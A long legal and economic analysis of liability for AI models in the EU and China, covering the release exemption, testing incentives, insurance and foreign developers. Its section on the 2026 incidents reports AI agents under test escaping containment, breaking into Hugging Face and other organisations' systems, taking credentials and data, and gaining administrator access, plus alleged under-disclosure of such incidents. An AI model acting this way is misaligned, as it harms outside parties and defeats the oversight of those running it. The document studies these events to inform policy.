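Under Article 11 of the revised Directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Putting into service means the first commercial use in the EU, if that comes before any such supply. In China, the equivalent defence in Article 41 of the Product Quality Law depends on whether the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The 2023 draft, which is not law, uses the same test. Neither text defines "put into circulation".

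The exemption makes sense for a charger, because a prototype being tested can do little harm outside the laboratory. But an AI model being tested can harm people on other continents if it gains access to the internet.

In *Veedfald*, the case about the hospital fluid, the Court of Justice said that the exemption mainly covers products that someone other than the manufacturer took out of the production process. It also covers uses the manufacturer did not intend, such as the use of an unfinished product. A research model that escapes from a test fits this description well. But the Court reads the exemption narrowly, and refused to apply it to the healthcare provider, which had used the fluid to treat a patient but never sold it.

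Use by staff is a harder case. Suppose a developer lets its engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model for everyday programming, and the model wipes a stranger's family photographs from a server. The stranger can argue that the developer put the model into service, because this was its first commercial use in the EU. The developer can reply that the AI Act's definition of putting into service mentions a company's own use, while the Directive's does not. After *Veedfald*, the stranger has a reasonable case. The stranger would not have one if all the engineers worked outside the EU, for example in San Francisco.

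A limited preview for selected customers is probably a release, since the developer supplies the model for use, even if it charges nothing. The developer might argue that these customers are testers, because under the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, handing over pre-production units for testing does not count as placing them on the market. That argument is much stronger for an outside laboratory that looks for faults than for a bank that uses the preview to answer its customers.

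| Use of the model | Released under the revised Directive? | In circulation under Chinese law in force? (AI that counts as a product) |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal test of a research model** | No | No |
| **Everyday work by the developer's staff** | Arguably, if they use it in the EU | Probably not |
| **Fault-finding by an outside laboratory** | Probably not | Probably not |
| **Preview for selected customers** | Probably | Probably if they pay, unclear if they do not |
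| **Test of a public model without its safeguards** | Disputable | Disputable |

In the last case, a claimant would argue that the developer released the model long ago. The developer would reply that it never supplied the version without safeguards. EU law gives this reply some support, because removing a filter can turn a model into a new product.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. One model was a research prototype it never meant to release. Another was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already public, since OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part.

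According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained login credentials and some private data, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the models had accessed five customer datasets.

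California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also names other organisations, including the Wikimedia Foundation and the German site DseWiki (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The state also alleges that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

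Anthropic then checked 141,006 runs of its own tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. According to TechSpot, the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research system. They were working in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside partner. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected.

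The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it took unauthorised actions online. Anyone harmed by these actions might have to sue the institute rather than the developer.

### What the victims could claim

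The revised Directive does not compensate companies or cover copied data, so it would not have helped Hugging Face even if OpenAI had already released every model involved. The exemption for unreleased products would matter more if a test injured someone.

Suppose a model under test enters a Leipzig clinic's network and changes the settings of an infusion pump, causing a patient to receive an overdose. Because the developer was only testing the model, the patient has to prove under section 823 of the German Civil Code that the developer was careless. If a customer had been using a released version, the patient could rely on strict liability.

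OpenAI's report shows what such proof might look like. An internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed the tests. OpenAI says its own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but Stanciuc writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

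OpenAI could reply that its models exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and that no similar incident had happened before. The second argument will not work for the next developer, because under fault liability each published incident raises the level of care a court can demand.

The patient may find it easier to sue the pump's manufacturer. If the pump was easier to break into than people were entitled to expect, it was defective, and the manufacturer would be strictly liable. The manufacturer would owe the same amount even though someone else's model attacked the pump, and would have to pay the patient before trying to recover the money from the developer.

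Claims by businesses depend on national law. Germany's section 823 protects health, property and similar rights but generally not pure economic loss, so a German company might not recover the cost of investigating a break-in. The French rule on fault covers such losses. French law also makes whoever has custody of a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault, but lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a "thing". People whose personal records an agent has read may have a claim under EU data protection law, if it applies to the developer.

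In China, a patient or a company would sue under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the same fault rule that the Hangzhou Internet Court applied to the chatbot. A claimant could also try Article 1236, which imposes strict liability for highly dangerous activities. The Hangzhou court did not consider a chatbot's answers highly dangerous, but the argument is stronger when a company has reduced a model's safeguards and told it to attack computers. Still, the activities the Code lists are physical, so a court might well refuse to extend Article 1236 to such a test.

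If two companies run a test together, the claimant also has to find out which of them made the mistake. In Anthropic's case it could have been Anthropic, Irregular or both.

The first lawsuits came in California, from parties other than Hugging Face. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit relies on a Californian rule, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. European and Chinese courts would probably reject that defence too, but under fault liability a claimant still has to trace the escape to a human mistake.

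OpenAI calls the nonprofit's suit "completely without merit". It says the state's suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits and penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation, but the penalties would not compensate the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

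### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with its draft of the revised Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive kept fault liability but aimed to make fault easier to prove by giving claimants two kinds of help.

First, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claimant had a plausible case and had already tried to get the evidence from the company. If the company refused to obey the order, the court would presume that the company had breached the relevant duty of care.

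The second was a presumption of causation. Suppose the Leipzig patient proves that the developer ignored a legal duty to monitor its tests. She may still be unable to prove that monitoring would have stopped the model, because that depends on how the model works. Under Article 4 of the proposal, the court would have presumed this link if three conditions were met:

- The developer had breached a duty meant to protect against this kind of damage.
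- The breach had probably influenced what the AI system did.
- The system's behaviour had caused the injury.

For AI that was not high-risk, the court also had to find that proving the link would be excessively difficult. The developer could rebut the presumption.

The proposal did not exempt unreleased AI, so it could have helped victims of a test. But a research prototype would probably not have counted as a high-risk system, in which case the patient would have had no right to disclosure under the proposal. She would have needed other evidence of the developer's carelessness before she could rely on the presumption.

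The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament in October 2026 that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight. Stanciuc also links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations can be true, since that drive gave the Commission little reason to keep pursuing an unpopular bill.

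### The debate in the European Parliament

The incidents led members of the European Parliament to raise the subject again in the plenary debate of 22 October 2026. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Her colleague Sergey Lagodinsky cited the escaped agents as a reason for stronger safeguards.

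Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Síkela pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. But the centre-right is divided. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime with mandatory testing before release, incident reporting and liability requirements.

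Kokalari's argument is more convincing about prevention than about compensation. The AI Act can punish a careless developer, but fines do not compensate victims, as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei told Tech Policy Press. The revised Directive entitles victims to compensation, but only for harm from released products. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, similarly says that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that cause harm.

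But the old directive would not close this gap, because victims would still have to prove fault, usually without a right to see the developer's records. Van Sparrentak's proposal goes further. To help an organisation in Hugging Face's position, a new law would also have to protect companies and cover data that an intruder has copied.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed a liability framework for any developer whose model can mount a cyberattack by itself, according to a Politico report summarised by Stanciuc. A rule based on what a model can do would cover research prototypes as well as released products. It would also need a test of which models are capable enough, and the developer usually holds the results. How much the rule would help victims depends on whether they would have to prove fault.

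### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission is examining the incidents under the AI Act. Its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed on 14 October that its AI Office had asked developers for information. The office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk dates the first requests to late August and says Meta reportedly received one too.

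The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could begin in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

Lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before release. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and these break-ins were not planned. The Commission has a better argument for coverage under Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to control systemic risks from development as well as from use. The research exemption is also weaker for a model already on the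 market, as GPT-5.6 Sol apparently was.

### What makes developers contain their tests

The gap in strict liability probably weakens developers' incentive to isolate tests. Suppose better isolation costs a developer 1 million euros a year and would prevent 3 million euros in losses to outsiders. If the developer had to pay for all those losses, isolation would save it money. But if outsiders can prove fault in only one case in five, the developer expects to pay 600,000 euros without better isolation, so leaving the test environment as it is would be cheaper.

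Developers might object that strict liability for tests would discourage them from looking for dangerous abilities before release. That would be a serious problem, since an untested model can do far more damage once millions of people use it. But a developer would pay only if a test harmed an outsider, and the developer could still run the same test offline, although this would make some tests slower or less realistic.

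Developers also have their own reasons to contain tests. OpenAI's agents attacked its own network as well as other companies' systems. Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the research prototype, delayed its largest training runs and accepted stricter controls that slowed its research. It also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. Anthropic gave METR access to its records and staff for a similar investigation. The companies spent time and money on these measures although no court had ordered them to.

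Concern for reputation encourages developers to be careful only if the public learns about incidents, and if California's figures are right, OpenAI had not disclosed about two thirds of its incidents. Contracts can help prevent incidents. A developer can require a testing partner to check that an environment is isolated and to pay if it is not, and large customers can demand similar precautions from the developer. But an organisation that a model breaks into usually has no contract with the developer or the testing partner that covers such an attack.

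The remaining option is action by regulators, whose power over tests in the EU depends on how far the research exemption extends. China's Interim Measures do not apply until a developer offers its model to the public, so the security assessment comes too late to control early tests. The Cybersecurity Law forbids breaking into other people's networks, but it was written for human intruders, and the authorities would have to decide who is responsible when a model breaks in without instructions.

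## How liability changes a developer's choices about testing and release

A safety test costs money and delays a release, and most of the people it protects are people the developer does not know. Liability gives the developer a financial reason to run the test, because some of the injuries it prevents would otherwise lead to claims. That reason is stronger when the developer expects to pay for more of the harm.

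### Two tests under four rules

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard economic model. A company spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that always pays for the whole harm bears this same sum, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is also best for society.

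Suppose a developer is about to release a medical chatbot that has a 4 percent chance of causing injuries worth 100 million euros. Without further tests, the expected loss is 4 million euros. Test A costs 1 million, including repairing whatever it finds, and cuts the chance of harm to 2 percent. Test B, which builds on A, costs another 1 million and cuts the chance to 0.5 percent. Both are worthwhile for society, since Test A prevents 2 million euros in expected losses and Test B another 1.5 million.

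The table shows what the developer itself expects to pay for tests and claims, in millions of euros.

| Rule | No test | Test A | Tests A and B | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full strict liability** | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Both tests |
| **Strict liability with a defence that excuses 40% of losses** | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | Test A |
| **Fault liability that requires only Test A** | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Test A |
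| **Strict liability, but people claim only 40% of losses** | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | No test |

With the defence, Test B saves the developer only 0.9 million euros in expected claims, which is less than the test costs. Under fault liability, running Test A removes all liability, so Test B would save the developer nothing, although it would protect patients. If patients claim only 40 percent of their losses, even Test A saves the developer 0.8 million euros. Strict liability makes Test A worthwhile for the developer if it expects to bear more than half of the losses, and Test B if it expects to bear more than two thirds.

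Finland would come closest to full strict liability if it passes its bill. Most other EU states keep the defence for risks that could not be discovered, as does the Chinese law in force for physical products such as robots. Chinese courts will probably apply fault liability to chatbots. China's 2023 draft, which is not law, would give people longer to bring claims, and this could raise the share of losses that they claim.

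Under fault liability, a court could also make the developer run both tests by requiring them, but the judges would have to know that Test B existed and was worth its cost. Under strict liability, as Shavell points out, a court only has to measure the harm, because the company works out for itself which precautions are worth taking. This is an advantage for AI, because a judge can check whether a developer ran a particular test but can hardly tell how carefully its engineers studied the results.

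### Whether to release the model at all

Liability also affects whether a developer releases a model. Under fault liability, a careful company pays for none of the accidents that still happen, so in Shavell's model it engages in a risky activity too often. Suppose the developer expects to earn 2 million euros from the chatbot, before the costs of tests and claims. Under full strict liability, those costs are at least 2.5 million, so it keeps the chatbot off the market. Under fault liability, it runs Test A, releases the chatbot and keeps 1 million, although patients can expect to lose 2 million.

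Full strict liability can keep a product off the market even when its release would benefit society. If the chatbot's users would gain 1 million euros more than they pay for it, releasing it after both tests would leave society half a million euros better off, but full strict liability would prevent the release. In *Liability for Unknown Risks*, Faure, Visscher and Weber give the example of a swine flu vaccine that manufacturers were willing to sell only after the US government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuit. They recommend caution in imposing liability for unknown risks on products that serve an important social goal, such as new cancer medicines.

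The American law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should support useful AI through grants, tax credits and prizes instead of letting developers pass their risks on to others. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 500,000 euros would make the release profitable without weakening the developer's reasons to run both tests. Exempting the developer from liability would weaken those reasons, and the most dangerous products would gain most from the exemption. Subsidies are difficult, however, because a government has to know which products deserve them.

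### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The table's flat discount for the development risk defence is too simple, because whether the defence applies depends on what tests could reveal. Critics can object that developers therefore benefit from ignorance, since their own research may defeat the defence.

The objective standard of knowledge works well for known tests, because a developer gains nothing by remaining ignorant of what they would reveal. Suppose Test B is a published method that any competent laboratory could use. If the developer skips it, the defects it would have revealed still count as discoverable, and the defence fails. The defence can excuse only the 0.5 percent chance of harm that would remain after both tests. The developer then expects to pay 3.5 million euros if it runs no test, 2.5 million if it runs Test A and 2 million if it runs both, so running both is cheapest.

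Suppose that nobody has invented Test B, and that only the developer could, because the work requires access to the model's training data and internal workings. If the developer runs only Test A, a court may find that nobody could have discovered the remaining defects, which would leave the developer with a total cost of 1 million euros. Inventing and running Test B would raise that to 2 million. The developer therefore stops after Test A, and patients bear 1.5 million in expected losses that Test B would have prevented. It would invent Test B only if it thought a court was more than two-thirds likely to reject the defence. Frontier developers are often in this position, since outsiders seldom have the access that such research needs.

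Faure and colleagues explain how the legal standard affects a company's incentive to do research. A company that is strictly liable without a defence benefits from research whatever the result. If its product is safer than expected, it can save on precautions, and if the product is more dangerous, it can prevent injuries it would have to pay for. But if a court judges the company only by what it actually knew, discovering a danger just adds to its costs. They therefore want courts to ask what the company should have known, and to accept the defence only if further research would have cost more than it was worth.

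By that standard, the defence should fail in the example even if no scientist had thought of Test B, because it costs 1 million euros and prevents 1.5 million in losses. Faure and colleagues add that courts might expect some companies to know more than the current state of science, if they can easily learn about a danger. Frontier developers fit that description well. However, the defence in the revised Directive does not depend on what additional research would have cost.

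A standard can also demand too much. Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should ‘State of the Art’ Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, find that the effect of a state-of-the-art defence depends on whether courts compare a product with customary practice or with the most advanced technology. According to Faure and colleagues, the pair's later work shows that customary practice tends to produce too little safety and the advanced standard too much. The Hangzhou court's approach is closer to customary practice, and the EU's to the advanced standard. A developer in the EU might therefore spend 1 million euros on a test that prevents only 200,000 euros of harm, because it fears a court will blame it for falling behind the most advanced technology.

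In the EU, a developer can lose the defence that a defect could not have been discovered if an outside study reveals the defect while the developer still controls the model. Developers therefore probably have little incentive to avoid research into dangers that users will soon notice, and more incentive to avoid research into rare failures that only someone with access to the model could explain.

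Under current Chinese law, a robot maker has more to gain from not knowing about defects, because research after release cannot defeat the defence, but discovering a defect can expose the company to recall duties and punitive damages. In a paper on recalls, Ben-Shahar finds a similar problem in product liability law more generally. Such law can weaken a manufacturer's incentive to learn about the dangers of products already in use, and heavier liability after a recall can lead the manufacturer to leave those products on the market longer.

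### Publishing and sharing test results

A developer that finds a danger also has to decide whom to tell. Ben-Shahar's *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* is about how liability affects a manufacturer's research when courts use information that emerged only after the product went on sale. According to Faure and colleagues, he argues that a company may still do research in the hope of good results, but try to keep bad ones secret. In the EU, secrecy is risky because a court can order the developer to disclose its records. But an injured person has to sue first, and may not suspect that the software caused the injury.

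Once a developer publishes its discovery of a danger, that knowledge is accessible to the whole industry, so neither the developer nor its competitors can call the defect undiscoverable in models they still control. A developer that has already repaired the flaw might welcome this because it would put more pressure on competitors than on itself, but one with the same flaw in five older models would probably hesitate to publish.

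Private sharing between companies has a similar effect. Suppose a developer sends a competitor a confidential report on a training method that makes models give dangerous medical advice. The competitor can use the report to protect its users, but having it on file would make it much harder for the competitor to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. The competitor's lawyers might prefer not to receive such reports, even though its engineers would want to read them.

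The US Food and Drug Administration normally publishes reports of accidents with medical devices, but between 1999 and 2019 it also collected reports for 100 product categories in a separate database that it never made public. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that public access to reports significantly affected how likely companies were to be sued. An AI developer may therefore have a financial reason to resist a public register of accidents, even if the register would help others avoid them.

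Galasso and Luo also note that American lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the change may be used as evidence that the original was defective. AI developers could worry about repairing a model for the same reason. They should have less to worry about in the EU, where a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective, and where failing to repair a known danger hurts a developer in court more than repairing it does.

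Legislators can reduce these problems by requiring tests and reports directly. California's S.B. 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and their safeguards. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the law does not focus on liability for harm, unlike the bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier. A developer cannot avoid a required report by choosing not to look. But if it must publish everything it finds, it may have less reason to investigate beyond what the law requires.

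### Losses larger than the company's assets

Even full strict liability has little effect on a company that could not pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since that is all they can lose. He also gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions in damage. The company may spend too little on safety, or build a plant that it should not build.

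Suppose a start-up with assets of 40 million euros develops the medical chatbot. An accident would cost patients 100 million but the start-up only 40 million, so it runs neither test, as in the last row of the table. Test A would be financially worthwhile for the start-up only if it had assets of more than 50 million, and Test B only if it had more than about 67 million.

Fault liability gives the start-up a stronger incentive to test. If the court requires only Test A, the start-up needs assets of just 25 million euros for the test to be worth its cost, because passing it removes the liability entirely instead of halving its probability. If the court requires both tests, assets of 50 million are enough. Shavell shows that fault liability generally has this advantage over strict liability when companies cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. China's approach to chatbots could therefore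 make some poorly funded start-ups test more than the EU's would. The advantage shrinks if patients struggle to prove fault. If the start-up expected only half of them to succeed, it would need assets of 50 million for Test A to be worth its cost.

Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. A reply, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care than fault liability when care costs money, as AI tests do. One reason money can matter is that a company facing bankruptcy would lose its cash anyway, which makes spending on tests slightly cheaper. The start-up has a 2 percent chance of bankruptcy after Test A, so spending a million euros on the test reduces the claims it can expect to pay by only 20,000 euros. It therefore still runs Test A under fault liability but not under strict liability.

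A frontier developer can normally pay 100 million euros, so inability to pay becomes a problem only at much larger losses. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil's solution is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking part. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

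Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation is in place. They worry that courts adapt too slowly and that reckless developers will ignore the risk of being sued. Weil replies that legislators can write the liability rules in advance and require developers to buy insurance. Juries would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but Weil argues that regulators must estimate it too, and with less information, because they act before any system has failed.

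A more serious difficulty is that the developer pays only if a near miss happens. If the dangerous system has a one in ten chance of leading to a near miss, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil concedes that the approach does not work well if near misses are unlikely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore set higher punitive damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

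Neither the EU nor China has a rule like the one Weil proposes. China's 2023 draft, which is not law, would cap punitive damages. Under that cap, the participants in Weil's example could receive at most 20 million dollars in total, a hundredth of what he proposes.

### Harm that nobody claims for

Developers also escape liability when injured people do not sue. If the chatbot's 100 million euros of harm falls on 100 patients, each has lost a million and has good reason to go to court, but if it is spread over 5 million users, each has lost only 20 euros and hardly anyone will sue. Faure and colleagues call this "rational apathy". They add that people may also fail to sue because the harm appears years later or because they cannot trace it to one company. For example, someone who followed bad medical advice from three chatbots might be unable to tell which one caused the harm.

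Rules on evidence can affect the developer's choice as much as the defence does. If better access to records and presumptions of defect raised the share of losses that people successfully claim from 40 to 70 percent, the developer would run both tests instead of neither. The EU's enacted rules could have this effect for the losses they cover.

Liability cannot address some harms. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model whose ideas help its competitors catch up. Another developer then feels pressure to hurry, takes less care and releases a system that injures someone. No court would plausibly hold the first company liable for that injury, so Weil accepts that some direct regulation may be needed.

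Regulation applies even if a company cannot pay damages or nobody sues. According to Faure and colleagues, a regulator can also collect existing knowledge once for a whole industry, while companies can usually discover new dangers more easily because they work closely with the products. This suggests combining regulation with strict liability. A regulator could require Test A from every developer, and strict liability could give the most advanced developers a reason to invent Test B. Weil likewise argues that fault liability only makes companies adopt established safety practices, whereas strict liability rewards them for finding better ones.

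### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance can compensate victims when a developer cannot, and it can give developers a financial reason to test. In the example, an insurer that covers the whole loss and makes no profit would charge 4 million euros for an untested chatbot, 2 million after Test A and 0.5 million after both tests. The developer saves money by running both tests if the insurer can check which ones it ran, but neither test saves it anything if the insurer cannot check and charges everyone the same.

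The start-up with 40 million euros might not want insurance, because 60 percent of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the patients. A law could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this too tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how much care a company takes. Compulsory insurance may also keep companies with few assets out of useful activities. Weil would accept that some developers could not release their systems, because he sees an insurer's refusal to cover a system as a sign that it may be too dangerous. In comments on a California policy report, Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

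Insurers have improved cybersecurity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (2026) describes how insurers in the 2010s became nervous about cyberattacks because they could not assess the risk. As a result, precautions such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, became standard. An insurer can easily check whether a company uses this, but it is much harder to check whether a developer has thoroughly tested its model's medical advice.

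Many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report of 23 April 2026 that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS argues that many American businesses effectively cannot do anything they are unable to insure. A hospital might therefore stop using a chatbot, or ask the developer to promise to cover any claims.

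The effect of liability on testing depends on the developer's wealth. A rich developer without insurance bears the whole loss, so it has more reason to test than one whose insurer never checks on it. An uninsured start-up may test too little and leave its victims with claims against a bankrupt company. Specialist insurers such as Armilla AI and Testudo are trying to provide the missing insurance, according to an article published by the Institute for Law & AI and written by an employee of another of these start-ups.

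Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can also make insurance unnecessarily expensive, because many injured people already have health insurance. If the developer also insures against their injuries and adds the cost to its prices, consumers pay for cover twice, and the extra safety may not be worth it. The argument is weaker where the health insurer can recover its payments from the developer, as the revised Directive allows, because the developer's money then replaces the health insurer's, though recovering it still involves legal costs.

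### Evidence from other industries

No study yet appears to measure how liability changes what AI developers test or release. The best evidence is about American manufacturers, and it does not show that liability simply helps or harms innovation.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers' liability insurance costs with their research and development spending, using data from the early 1980s. Liability raised research intensity by 15 percent at average liability costs but lowered it at very high costs. This fits the idea that companies respond to moderate liability by improving their products, but give up on improving them when liability is extreme. However, the study compared different companies at one time, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. It also measured all research, not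 just safety research.

The clearest evidence of harm to innovation concerns medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a plastic used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market, even though most implant makers had nothing to do with Vitek.

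Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared implants with other devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others, while the suppliers' own innovation did not decline significantly. They estimated that the lost devices were worth at least 4.1 billion dollars a year, without subtracting the benefits of fewer injuries. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not design or make the implants from liability, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later.

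Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose product to many smaller companies, and if a medical start-up goes bankrupt, injured patients may sue the developer of the model inside its app. The developer might respond by forbidding medical uses. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. But unlike DuPont, which did not design the implants, a model's developer can often reduce the errors that injure people. Liability is therefore more likely to make the model safer than it was to make the plastic safer. Medical uses may also matter more to an AI developer's business than implants did to DuPont's.

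Galasso and Luo's 2024 study followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the company being sued was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product of that type. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the companies' patenting did not slow down. Devices introduced during or after litigation were safer than earlier ones.

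These results suggest that lawsuits may delay new products without stopping the research behind them. The delay could matter more in AI, where seven years is long enough for many generations of models. But a developer can replace a disputed model much faster than a device maker can redesign an implant and get it approved. American courts can also award punitive damages, which the revised Directive does not offer, so the same defect might put less financial pressure on a company in Europe.

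Evidence on the EU's 1985 directive is less precise. The Fondazione Rosselli had found only limited use of the development risk defence. Even so, most stakeholders the Commission consulted before the reform opposed abolishing it, as Izquierdo Grau reports. Companies may want to keep a defence they rarely need. But neither finding shows whether companies would have tested more, or released fewer products, without it.

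Finland and Luxembourg have long made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, but comparing them with their neighbours would likely reveal little about how this liability affects testing. Most manufacturers design their products for a much larger market, so the rules of two small countries would hardly change what they test. The same is probably true of an AI developer that sells one model worldwide.

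## Which foreign developers the rules reach, and where models are released

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. A person injured by a model in Germany may therefore have to sue a company on another continent and then collect damages from it. EU law reduces this problem by making certain companies inside the EU liable as well, while Chinese law relies mainly on the local seller.

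### Local defendants in the EU

The revised EU Directive treats manufacturers the same whether they are inside or outside the EU. Article 8 also lets an injured person claim from the importer, meaning whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. For a care robot made in Shenzhen, this is the firm that brings it in and sells it. A chatbot on American servers may have no importer if its developer deals with users directly, but large developers often supply Europeans through a subsidiary. OpenAI's European terms, for example, name an Irish company as the user's contracting partner. Such a company is probably the importer, because it is the first to supply the chatbot in the EU.

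The manufacturer's authorised representative is also liable. This is a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of general-purpose models to appoint one, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The Directive's definition seems broad enough to cover these representatives. A small compliance firm that keeps a developer's documents for 20,000 euros a year could then be strictly liable for a patient's injuries, so it should insist on insurance or an indemnity before accepting the mandate.

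If a foreign developer has no importer or representative in the EU, the injured person can claim compensation from a fulfilment service provider, a company that offers at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. This helps someone who orders a robot from an overseas website, but hardly helps a chatbot user, because a chatbot is supplied without any of these services.

Distributors are liable only if they fail to name a liable company in the EU, or the distributor that supplied them, within a month of the injured person's request. The same rule covers an online marketplace that leads an average consumer to believe that it supplies the product itself or controls the trader. An app store like this may be liable if it can name only a developer in California, so it has a reason to ask foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU.

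A company that builds a foreign model into its own product is liable alongside the model's developer. The injured person can claim full compensation from either, and the two must then divide the loss between themselves. Reed Smith advises companies to review their supply contracts, indemnities and insurance.

### Suing a foreign manufacturer in China

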